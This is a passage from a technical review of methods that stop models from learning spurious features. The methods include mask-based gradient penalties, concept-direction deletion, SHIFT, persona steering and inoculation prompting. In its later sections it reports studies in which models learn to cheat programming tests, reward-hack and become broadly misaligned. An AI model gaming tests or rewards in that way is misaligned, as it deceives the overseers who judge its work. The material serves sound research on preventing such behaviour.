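where the maximum is over all changes ξ no larger than ε. The second term is the steepest gradient for the marked pixels anywhere in a neighbourhood of the example. Only marked pixels change, so the developer can make the neighbourhood fairly large without forcing the model to ignore the rest of the picture.

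The sine model shows the advantage. In the next table, the starting point is a waterbird over water, and b can change by up to the amount in the first column.

| Largest change in b | Steepest slope of the score | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 4.44 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 6.28 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 6.28 | 4.018 |

The original penalty corresponds to the slope in the first row. With changes of only 0.1, the slope shows that the model is using the background, while the highest loss has hardly changed. But a different model could stay flat within 0.1 of either training value and change only in between. To rule that out, the neighbourhood has to reach from one background to the other.

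Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum with random changes, a search for the worst change, or interval bounds, much as Heo and colleagues did. Their formulas for these versions measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the example, not the gradient's size. Taken literally, these formulas wouldn't penalize a model that used the marked pixels in a perfectly linear way.

They tested all three against the earlier work's combination of interval bounds and gradient penalty. Their Decoy MNIST is the easier version, with one square in a corner. Decoy DERM adds similar coloured squares to small skin images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

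| Dataset | Earlier combination | R4, random | R4, search | R4, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Decoy DERM | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Decoy IMDB (text) | not tested | 74.0% | 83.0% | not tested |
| ISIC | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Leaves | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The version with interval bounds beat the earlier combination on all four datasets where they compared the two, though on ISIC the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. It is also the hardest version to use. Its accuracy on the two decoy image sets dropped quickly when they added or removed layers, and they didn't run it on the larger pretrained networks. They ran the search version on BERT and a standard image network, but both are small by today's standards.

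Ghitu and colleagues also computed bounds on how much the gradient for the marked pixels could vary near each example. On Decoy DERM, the average bound was 6,742 after ordinary training, 5,763 with the original penalty and 1.3 with the interval version of R4. The bounds may overstate the real variation, but they suggest that with the original penalty the gradient could still change a lot near the training examples.

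### Whether the masks did the work

In an appendix, Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of Decoy MNIST images with masks and left the other settings alone. Worst-group accuracy barely changed for any method that also penalised large weights, but it changed a lot when they altered the weight penalty. They suspect that in many earlier methods the weight penalty was either responsible for most of the effect or necessary for it.

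This fits the first theorem of Heo and colleagues, in which a zero gradient at the training points is useful only if the function is smooth. But a penalty on all weights contains no information about which feature is unwanted. So part of the success credited to naming on this dataset may have come from general smoothing, in an amount chosen because it happened to weaken the decoy. On Decoy DERM, however, fewer masks lowered accuracy somewhat, which suggests that masks matter more when the task is harder.

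In their main tests with few masks, Ghitu and colleagues therefore reduced the weight penalty in proportion to the number of masks. With this change, the original penalty and the interval bounds of Heo and colleagues got worse quickly as masks became scarce. On Decoy MNIST, the interval version of R4 used no weight penalty and kept its accuracy until there were no masks. It lost less than 10% of its accuracy when Ghitu and colleagues removed training images along with the masks.

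They also deliberately damaged the masks. Shrinking them had little effect, while enlarging them did the most harm because the larger masks also covered pixels the model needed. Moving the masks also did harm, especially on Decoy DERM. They conclude that a developer should probably prefer a few accurate masks to many inaccurate ones.

### Better heat maps without better predictions

In all these tests, the shortcut fitted neatly inside a mask. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used X-rays, where the shortcut's boundary is less clear. The two tasks were detecting an enlarged heart in images from two hospitals and detecting pneumonia in images taken from the front or the back. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital or one view, and in the test this pattern was reversed.

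They measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means the shortcut is misleading the model. They also measured how well the model's heat map overlapped with a mask of the relevant region, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the mask for pneumonia was the boxes that experts had drawn around signs of the disease.

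| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Irrelevant pixels shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Matching activations | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Shuffling scrambles everything outside the mask in the training images. The third method trains the network to have similar internal activations for each original image and its shuffled version. GradMask is a gradient penalty based on the difference between the scores for the two classes.

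In the table, better heat maps did not always come with better predictions. On the pneumonia images, GradMask had the best heat maps but predicted no better than guessing, while matching activations gave the best predictions with slightly worse heat maps than ordinary training. On the heart images, shuffling gave the best predictions without improving the heat maps. Predictions and heat maps did improve together on a made-up dataset in which a small box in the corner gave away the answer.

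The original penalty's poor result is weak evidence about the method. On both tasks, the search for good settings chose the weakest penalty in the allowed range, so the penalty was barely applied. GradMask is a fairer test of gradient penalties.

I think these results are compatible with the gains on decoys and leaves. A grey square is entirely outside the digit, so a mask can separate them. A different hospital or view can alter the whole X-ray, including the heart and lungs, and penalizing the pixels outside the mask can't remove a clue inside it. Viviano and colleagues suggest this explanation and caution that they used small datasets with very large shifts.

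Besides masks, they also needed held-out images in which the correlation was reversed, as in the test, to choose the strength of each penalty. When they instead used held-out images with the same skew as the training data and set the strength to 1, every method on the pneumonia task had an AUC below 0.5. Shuffling and GradMask still helped on the heart task, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. They recommend getting validation images from a different source, but a developer who has such images could also add some of them to the training set.

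### The same masks used in two ways

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) make the most direct comparison. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background that matched the clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test, it matched only as often as expected by chance.

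One study used the same outlines of the clothing either to penalise the network's gradients or to change its training data. The data method added a copy of each picture with everything except the clothing replaced by a uniform average colour. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The gradient methods raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, although they increased the share of the heat map that fell on the clothing by as much as 14 points.

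Dembinsky and colleagues checked what the networks were using by showing them the clothing alone and the shortcut alone. The copies most reliably made networks better at recognising the clothing and less able to answer from the shortcut. The gradient methods sometimes did this too, but their effects were smaller.

In one case, Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their methods on images with a corner square. Accuracy improved, the network relied more on the clothing, and the heat maps shifted towards the clothing. But the heat maps became a worse guide to which pixels would change the network's answer if altered. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heat maps had shifted further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour had. So the penalty can change both the heat maps and the behaviour, but a developer who looks only at the heat maps will probably overestimate how much the behaviour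 has changed.

This doesn't settle whether gradient penalties work. The researchers penalised the gradient only at each example, and didn't try the neighbourhood version of Ghitu and colleagues. Their penalty term was also sometimes up to 100 times smaller than the ordinary loss, while Ross and colleagues recommend making the two about equal. But Dembinsky and colleagues report that the penalty's effect levelled off even at low strengths, so a stronger one might not have helped much.

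Changing the masked pixels can also make a model perform worse. In the X-ray study, shuffling them lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50 when there was no misleading correlation to correct. Neither use of the mask worked well against the colour cast, because the cast also affects the clothing. It remains there in a copy with a plain background, and a penalty on the background doesn't stop the network from using it there.

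## Can a feature be named inside the network when it has no place in the input?

Many unwanted features in text are as hard to mask as the colour cast over the clothing pictures. A biography may reveal someone's gender through a pronoun, a first name, a women's college or the writer's choice of adjectives. If a language model flatters its users, the flattery usually lies in the tone of the whole answer, so there are no particular words to mark.

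A network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, as it computes its answer. Many human-recognisable concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. Someone who finds the direction for gender can use it to name that feature and then delete it, however the text expresses gender.

### Deleting a direction

To find such a *concept direction*, researchers often average the activations for examples with the concept and subtract the average for examples without it. They then scale the result to length 1 and call it v. For an activation h, the product h·v measures how far the activation points along the concept. The projection

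h′ = h − (h·v) v

removes that part and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

Suppose a network represents each biography as two numbers, and a classifier outputs "nurse" if their sum is positive. Being a nurse contributes (5, 0) and being a professor (−5, 0). Being a woman contributes (6, 8) and being a man (−6, −8), so the gender direction is v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Biography | Activation | Total | h·v | After deletion | New total |
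|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (11, 8) | 19 | 13 | (3.2, −2.4) | 0.8 |
| Male nurse | (−1, −8) | −9 | −7 | (3.2, −2.4) | 0.8 |
| Female professor | (1, 8) | 9 | 7 | (−3.2, 2.4) | −0.8 |
| Male professor | (−11, −8) | −19 | −13 | (−3.2, 2.4) | −0.8 |

Before the deletion, the classifier gets male nurses and female professors wrong, because gender changes the total by 14 and profession by only 5. Afterwards it gets all four groups right, but by a small margin. The two directions overlap, so deleting gender also removed some information about profession. Retraining the classifier on the new activations would widen the margin.

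If the training data contained only female nurses and male professors, averaging wouldn't find this direction. The difference between the two averages would be (22, 16), which mixes gender and profession, and deleting it would turn every training activation into (0, 0). The developer would need another source for the direction, such as text in which gender and profession vary separately.

Removing one direction may also not be enough. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell male-associated words from female-associated ones using word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They projected out the direction the classifier used, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. A linear classifier's accuracy at recovering gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0% right.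 They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 did.

The importance of the leftover information depends on the layers after the deletion. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest deleting just before a classifier's last layer. That layer is linear, so it can't use information that only a nonlinear model could recover. A deletion halfway through a network doesn't give this protection, because the later layers are nonlinear.

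### Cutting the bird feeder out of the hummingbird score

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet often label a picture of an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such shortcuts and then removed them without retraining.

They started from the last hidden layer of one network and, for each class, found the main ways in which its activations varied across the training pictures. For hummingbirds, one of these components tracked the feeder. The score for class k is then a sum,

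score(x) = constant + Σ αₗ(x)

where αₗ(x) is what component l adds for picture x.

For each class, a person reviewed ten components. They saw an image generated to maximize each component's value, the five training pictures where that value was largest, and heat maps. They marked a component as spurious if all of these pointed to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 components in 233 classes remained.

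The correction, called SpuFix, subtracts each marked component's positive contribution, max(αₗ(x), 0), from the class score. If a picture has a hummingbird score of 9 and the feeder component contributes 5 of it, the new score is 4. SpuFix keeps negative contributions because they may mean something different.

To test SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, each showing the feature without the class object. For each class, they measured the chance that a network gives a real picture of the class, such as a hummingbird, a higher probability for that class than a picture of only the spurious feature, such as a feeder. They then averaged the results over the classes. To apply SpuFix to other networks, they looked for the direction in each new network that best followed the original component.

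| Network | Before | After SpuFix | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network used to find the components | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% → 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% → 87.0% |

The large gain in the first row probably overstates SpuFix's benefit somewhat, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the test photographs partly by how strongly they activated the components that SpuFix cuts. The two ConvNeXt rows allow a rough comparison with adding data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset with separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, raised the score by 0.107, while SpuFix raised it by 0.016. But SpuFix needed no new pictures, and its 13 hours of labelling were far less work than building a dataset of that size.

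### Choosing the intended rule from perfectly matched biographies

A harder test is whether naming a feature inside a network can settle a case where the data fit two rules equally well. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built such a case from professional biographies. Their training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession matched perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

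To find parts that a person could understand, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here b is a constant, and the strengths fᵢ(x) are zero for most directions. Each direction tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The autoencoders learned from general text, where gender and profession vary more freely, so they could represent the two separately even though there was no way to tell them apart from the biographies alone.

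In the method, SHIFT, a program then estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if each component were set to zero. In this case, 67 components mattered. A person reads the passages where each one is most active and looks at which words it makes more likely. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies. They set those 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same matched biographies.

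They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. The second column is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 individual neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
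| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the classifier trained on balanced data on average and came within three points of it on the worst group, without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. When Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the 55 components most responsible for predicting gender, the worst group scored only 62.9%, so human judgement chose components better than this fairly direct measurement did. The researchers gave up on labelling individual neurons by hand because people couldn't make sense of them in this model, so the neurons in the second row also had the advantage of being chosen with balanced data.

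This is probably the best evidence that a developer can pick out the intended rule by naming the unwanted feature when the training labels don't distinguish the rule from the feature. Still, the task was easy in some ways. Any language model learns the concept of gender, and gender obviously shouldn't decide someone's profession. SHIFT also depends on good autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train. Those used here missed 1–15% of the variation in the activations, and a person can't inspect what they missed.

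*SAEBench* (2025) turned the task into an automated benchmark for autoencoders, using biographies and Amazon reviews. The score is the fraction of the gap that the deletion closes between the uncorrected classifier and one trained on the intended concept. By that measure, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

### Shortcuts spread over many layers

Deleting a concept at one point in a network works only if the shortcut passes through that point. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested how concentrated shortcuts are in one part of an image network. They divided several networks into six blocks and trained two versions of each network in parallel, one on clean pictures and one on pictures with a planted correlation. They shared some blocks between the versions to see what would have happened if only part of the network had learned from the skewed pictures.

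No single block fully accounted for the shortcut. When researchers planted a watermark that revealed the answer and let one block learn from clean pictures, at most 76% of the extra errors disappeared, and for most blocks the figure was much lower. The location also varied with the feature, as networks learned the watermark in early or middle blocks but learned gender in the CelebA photographs mainly in the block just before the last layer.

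In the Waterbirds experiments, over 99% of the extra errors disappeared when every block except the last layer learned from clean pictures, even though the last layer still learned from skewed ones. When only the last layer learned from clean pictures, between 67% and 80% disappeared. The earlier blocks, having learned from skewed pictures, had apparently lost some of the information about the birds. A deletion just before the last layer could stop a network from using the background, but it couldn't restore that information.

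Tsoy and Konstantinov studied only image networks and didn't test deletion. Their findings are less of a problem for SHIFT, which removes components throughout the network, than for a single projection in the middle. But the findings suggest that a developer can't choose one layer in advance and expect it to work for every shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend tailoring layer-specific corrections to the dataset and the type of network.

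### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Developers often worry that a language model might pick up traits such as flattery or malice from new training data. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method to prevent this, called preventative steering. Counterintuitively, it adds the direction for the unwanted trait to the activations during training and removes it afterwards.

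Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied the method independently. To get the direction for "evil", they had a model answer questions in an evil persona and in a good one, kept the answers that fitted, and averaged the activations of each set. The direction v is the first average minus the second. During fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), they replaced the activation h at one layer with

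h + εv

where ε sets the strength.

A toy calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the harmful training answers fit best when the activation along v is 10, and the model starts at 2. If the loss is ½(h − 10)², training pushes the activation up with a force of 8, and the model learns the trait. If the developer adds 8, the total is 10 and the model has nothing to learn. If they add 12, the total is 14, and training pushes the model's own activation down. Subtracting 8 instead doubles the upward push to 16. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a misaligned persona during training raised misaligned behaviour from about 24% to about 51%, which is consistent with this calculation.

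Grant and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on evil answers, and another model scored how evil the results were from 0 to 100. Steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3 on moderately evil data and from 91.7 to 33.3 on extremely evil data. The steering direction mattered, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait. When the model already had the trait, steering during further training could remove much of it, as the toy calculation suggests.

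They also measured directly how training pushed the activations. Ordinary training pushed them towards the trait, while training with steering pushed them away from it. However, steering still gave some protection when they removed this part of the training signal, so the toy calculation can't be the whole explanation.

Steering also made it harder for the model to learn other things from the same data. When Grant and colleagues put all the evil answers in capital letters, the model trained without steering wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while the model trained with steering wrote 50.8%. Stronger steering almost completely blocked both the evil answers and the capitals.

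A direction may also contain more than its name suggests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that taught them to hallucinate, or make up facts, and steered them with the hallucination direction. In one model, hallucination was still at 77.3% with the strongest steering, but the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change. This side effect was welcome and may have partly undone damage from the hallucination data, which seemed to weaken refusals by itself. With the flattery direction, the success rate of harmful requests in another model rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller change could be noise.

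### Comparisons with filtering and adding data

Researchers have recently begun to compare these methods with each other and with changes to the data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used nine tasks in which the training data taught one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice. One of the methods was concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which projects out unwanted directions during training and stops doing so afterwards. If the columns of Q are these directions, the projection is

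h′ = h − QQᵀh

which is the earlier formula extended to several directions at once. A person or another model chooses them by reading the text that activates each candidate most strongly.

On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than preventative steering between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. But the uncertainty was large, and Riché and colleagues took their directions from a different source than the original CAFT method does. The source can matter a lot. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that deleting a direction taken from a model trained on different data can make misbehaviour worse.

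Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between steering and added data in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, where the added data are ordinary, harmless examples mixed into the training data. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations.

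Steering prevented broad misalignment very well when the model learned from example answers. But when it learned by trial and error from rewards, steering could stop it from learning the task at all. Randomly chosen harmless examples didn't interfere with learning, but they prevented misalignment less reliably and made the answers less coherent. The best method overall was to add harmless examples that misaligned models find especially unlikely. If L is a model's average loss per token (a word or part of one) on an answer, each example gets the score

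(L of misaligned models − L of aligned model) / (L of aligned model + a small constant)

An answer with losses of 2.0 and 1.0 scores about 1, while one with losses of 1.1 and 1.0 scores about 0.1. They added the highest-scoring examples but left out refusals because they made the model less coherent. The selection still relies in a way on naming, because someone has to train misaligned models to show what the data should counteract.

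Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked at removing data instead. They worked with preference data, pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and altered 5% of the pairs to reward an unwanted trait. They then tried four corrections. One was steering, and another was an inoculation prompt, an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait. The third was reward shaping, which uses

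r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly the answer shows the trait, for instance by its projection onto the trait's direction, and λ sets the strength. The fourth was to filter out the individual tokens that expressed the trait.

Filtering was less reliable than the other three for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, which can't be clearly located in the text. For formatting habits such as bold type, emoji and tables, token filtering and reward shaping worked best. Internal directions therefore seem most useful for features that a mask can't mark. When a feature can be located in the text, removing it from the data can work at least as well.

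Bhalla and colleagues also used internal components to find out what to correct. Before training, they compared which autoencoder components were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and showed people the largest differences with examples. These differences predicted most of the changes that training caused (R² = 0.9). In Dolci, a widely used public dataset, they found many pairs that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and a model trained on the dataset did become less safe.

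A feature named inside one network can also be used to filter the training data for another. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used sparse autoencoders to label the medical tokens in a pretraining dataset, then trained a classifier that needs little compute to label them at scale. They removed those tokens before training new models, as a test case for removing dangerous knowledge. Filtering tokens did less harm to other abilities than filtering whole documents. For their largest models, token filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000.

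## Can an unwanted trait be named in a training prompt?

Deleting or adding a direction requires access to a model's activations. A developer can also name an unwanted trait in words, by putting an instruction that asks for the trait in front of each training example. If the training answers are full of insults, the developer adds "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" to each request, fine-tunes the model on the same answers, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model usually ends up less insulting than if it had been trained without the instruction.

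Two teams independently developed this method, *inoculation prompting*, and published it in October 2025 in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mostly on emergent misalignment, for instance from training on insecure code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked on flawed training data for ordinary tasks such as programming. The method resembles preventative steering, but the developer only has to edit the prompts.

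### Learning capitals without learning Spanish

In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues took short maths problems and had a model rewrite the correct answers in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers also responds to unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish. If the developer wants only the capitals, filtering can't help, because every example has both traits, just as every waterbird in the perfectly matched pictures was over water.

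Tan and colleagues added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example as a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. A toy calculation shows why this might work. Suppose each trait is a yes-or-no choice, and the model turns a number z into the probability of showing the trait, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When the training answer shows the trait, the loss is −log p, and training raises z in proportion to 1 − p.

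| Training prompt | Trait | Probability before training | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| None | Capitals | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| Asks for Spanish | Spanish | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Asks for Spanish | Capitals | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

Without the prompt, training pushes equally hard towards both traits. With it, Spanish is already likely, so the push towards Spanish is about 100 times weaker, while the push towards capitals is unchanged. When the developer removes the prompt, the model should stop writing in Spanish but keep writing in capitals. This assumes it learned to write in capitals in general, not just after this prompt.

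GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, behaved roughly as this predicts. After inoculation against Spanish, it almost never answered general questions in Spanish and often wrote in capitals, though less often than without inoculation. After inoculation against capitals, it answered in Spanish and never wrote in capitals.

Tan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with two system prompts. Each cell gives the share of answers in capitalised English, then the share in Spanish without capitals.

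| Training | Tested with "You are a helpful assistant." | Tested with "Be concise." added |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 1% / 3% | 2% / 0% |
| Inoculated against Spanish | 35% / 4% | 75% / 0% |
| Inoculated against capitals | 0% / 100% | 0% / 96% |

Inoculation against capitals worked almost perfectly. Inoculation against Spanish produced the wanted combination in 35% of answers with the first test prompt, and adding two words to it more than doubled that share. So how well inoculation seems to work can depend a lot on the test prompt.

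### Why the wording matters

If the mechanism is right, an inoculation prompt should work only when the model connects it with the trait. Tan and colleagues tested this by creating such a connection. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." Then they trained it on German answers alone. When "You are a helpful assistant." came before these answers, the model started speaking German even as Bob, but when "You are Alice." came before them, it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, "You are Alice." gave no such protection. A version with capitals showed a weaker effect.

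They also found that when a model was trained on insecure code, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of the emergent misalignment. A longer prompt about writing code with subtle errors did too, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared this with how well the prompt inoculated the model against that behaviour. The correlation was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 for both flattery and cheating on programming tests. They suggest that developers try several prompts on the model before training and pick the one that brings out the most unwanted behaviour.

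Some results don't fit this picture. Wichers and colleagues inoculated a base version of Qwen 2, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. None of their prompts made it cheat before training, but some still worked very well as inoculations. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers that an owl-loving copy of it had written. The share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. A prompt about loving owls and one about hating them both prevented this, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had mainly learned to give the word "owl" more weight.

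Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. In the flattery test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

In a discussion of the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the Wichers team says they changed their mind about how the method works. The original idea was that the new instruction made the bad behaviour a form of obedience, so training no longer taught the model to disobey. The member now thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, which removes the pressure for training to strengthen a "reward hacking persona". This explanation is close to the toy calculation and implies that a prompt has to bring out the trait strongly enough to work.

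Naming an unwanted trait in a training prompt can be difficult when the trait is harmful. Riché and colleagues found that their inoculation prompts often failed to produce harmful advice, perhaps because the model refused. They tried ten rewordings, and the best was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." Their alternative, the inoculation adapter, is a small set of extra weights trained to produce the trait, which doesn't depend on the model following a prompt. They freeze these weights while a second set learns the task, then discard the first set.

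### Hacked tests and misleading reviews

Wichers and colleagues trained models on programming problems in which each request came with one test that the solution should pass. The training solutions cheated by simply returning the correct answer for that test. If the test was to find the third prime number, the function might return 5 whatever the input. The inoculation prompts told the model to cheat in this way, as in "Your code should only work on the provided test case". To see whether the trained models had learned to cheat, the researchers ran the models' code on two tests that the models had not seen.

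Inoculation reduced cheating and increased the share of correct solutions. With two of the four prompts, Qwen 2 ended up better than before training, even though every training solution was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. When half of the training solutions were cheats, all four prompts produced a better model than the original. Inoculation also worked better than training normally and asking for a general solution only at test time. Mixtral, which already followed instructions, improved only slightly over the original model.

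The restaurant reviews are closer to the shortcuts in image classifiers. Llama 3 8B had to predict a review's score from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. The inoculation prompt named the shortcut, for example by stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others.

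In this test, the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, measured against a model trained on data without the misleading pattern. Unlike the perfectly matched bird data, however, the training reviews still gave the model some incentive to use the text, because it had to distinguish a 3 from a 4.

Wichers and colleagues also tried inoculation on data that didn't need it and found no significant loss on the main tasks, though in one of two checks the model became worse at following instructions. They warn that inoculation may weaken with longer training, perhaps because training changes how the model interprets the prompt.

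### Emergent misalignment and production training

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three narrow datasets that each made it broadly misaligned. One contained insecure code and another contained reward hacks, solutions that score well without doing the task. The third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases, and the same prompt worked on two other models.

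The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so the method didn't make the data safe to train on. It mainly prevented the behaviour from spreading to other topics. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because their prompt named the broad malice and not the coding fault.

Anthropic has said that it started using inoculation in training its Claude models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and others at the company on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The model learned to hack its programming tasks and became misaligned more generally. Telling it during training that such hacks were acceptable reduced the misalignment by 75–90%.

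That result depended on the training method. Anthropic's researchers also took finished attempts, rewrote the prompts to permit hacking, and fine-tuned the model on the result. This left considerable misalignment, especially when the model worked as an agent. The best production evidence therefore applies to a model learning from its own attempts under the inoculation prompt, not to the fine-tuning used in most published experiments.

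### Would any fixed prompt do the same?

An inoculation prompt is itself a spurious feature. If it appears before every training example, the rules "write in capitals" and "write in capitals after being told to speak Spanish" fit the data equally well. A model that learned the second rule would stop writing in capitals once the developer removed the prompt. The unwanted trait, speaking Spanish, could disappear for the same reason, and in a test without the prompt this would look like successful inoculation.

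Riché and Warncke (2026) call this effect *conditionalization* in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. It ties any trait to any fixed pattern in the training data, even an unrelated one, whereas real inoculation should mostly affect the trait named in the prompt. To separate the two effects, they repeated seven experiments based on the October 2025 papers and added two kinds of prompt.

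The first kind of prompt was irrelevant to the trait, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." If an irrelevant prompt also suppresses a trait, naming the trait can't be the reason. The second kind was the inoculation prompt reworded in many ways, often thousands. The model is still told to show the unwanted trait, but there is no single sentence for its behaviour to become tied to.

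| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppress a trait | Inoculation suppresses the wanted trait too | Rewording brings the wanted trait back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of habits, such as French and playfulness | Strong effect | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacks | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
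| Toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Test-case hacking | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

In the three middle rows, the "wanted" trait is the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code, and the unwanted one is broad misalignment.

With one fixed prompt, inoculation often removed much of what the model was supposed to learn. Rewording the prompt usually restored it. In one case, where the model was supposed to learn French but not capitals, rewording restored the French without the capitals. More often, the unwanted trait came back too. With insecure code, rewording removed the whole benefit of inoculation. Training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant." reduced misalignment substantially, although neither prompt names anything bad.

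Riché and Warncke also point out that some inoculation prompts ask for exactly what the training answers contain. The model can produce those answers from the start, so it learns almost nothing from training, good or bad. They saw this in their version of the test-case hacking experiment, where one prompt also stopped the model from learning the wanted behaviour. This can't fully explain the original result, though, because two inoculated models in that experiment solved more problems than they had before training.

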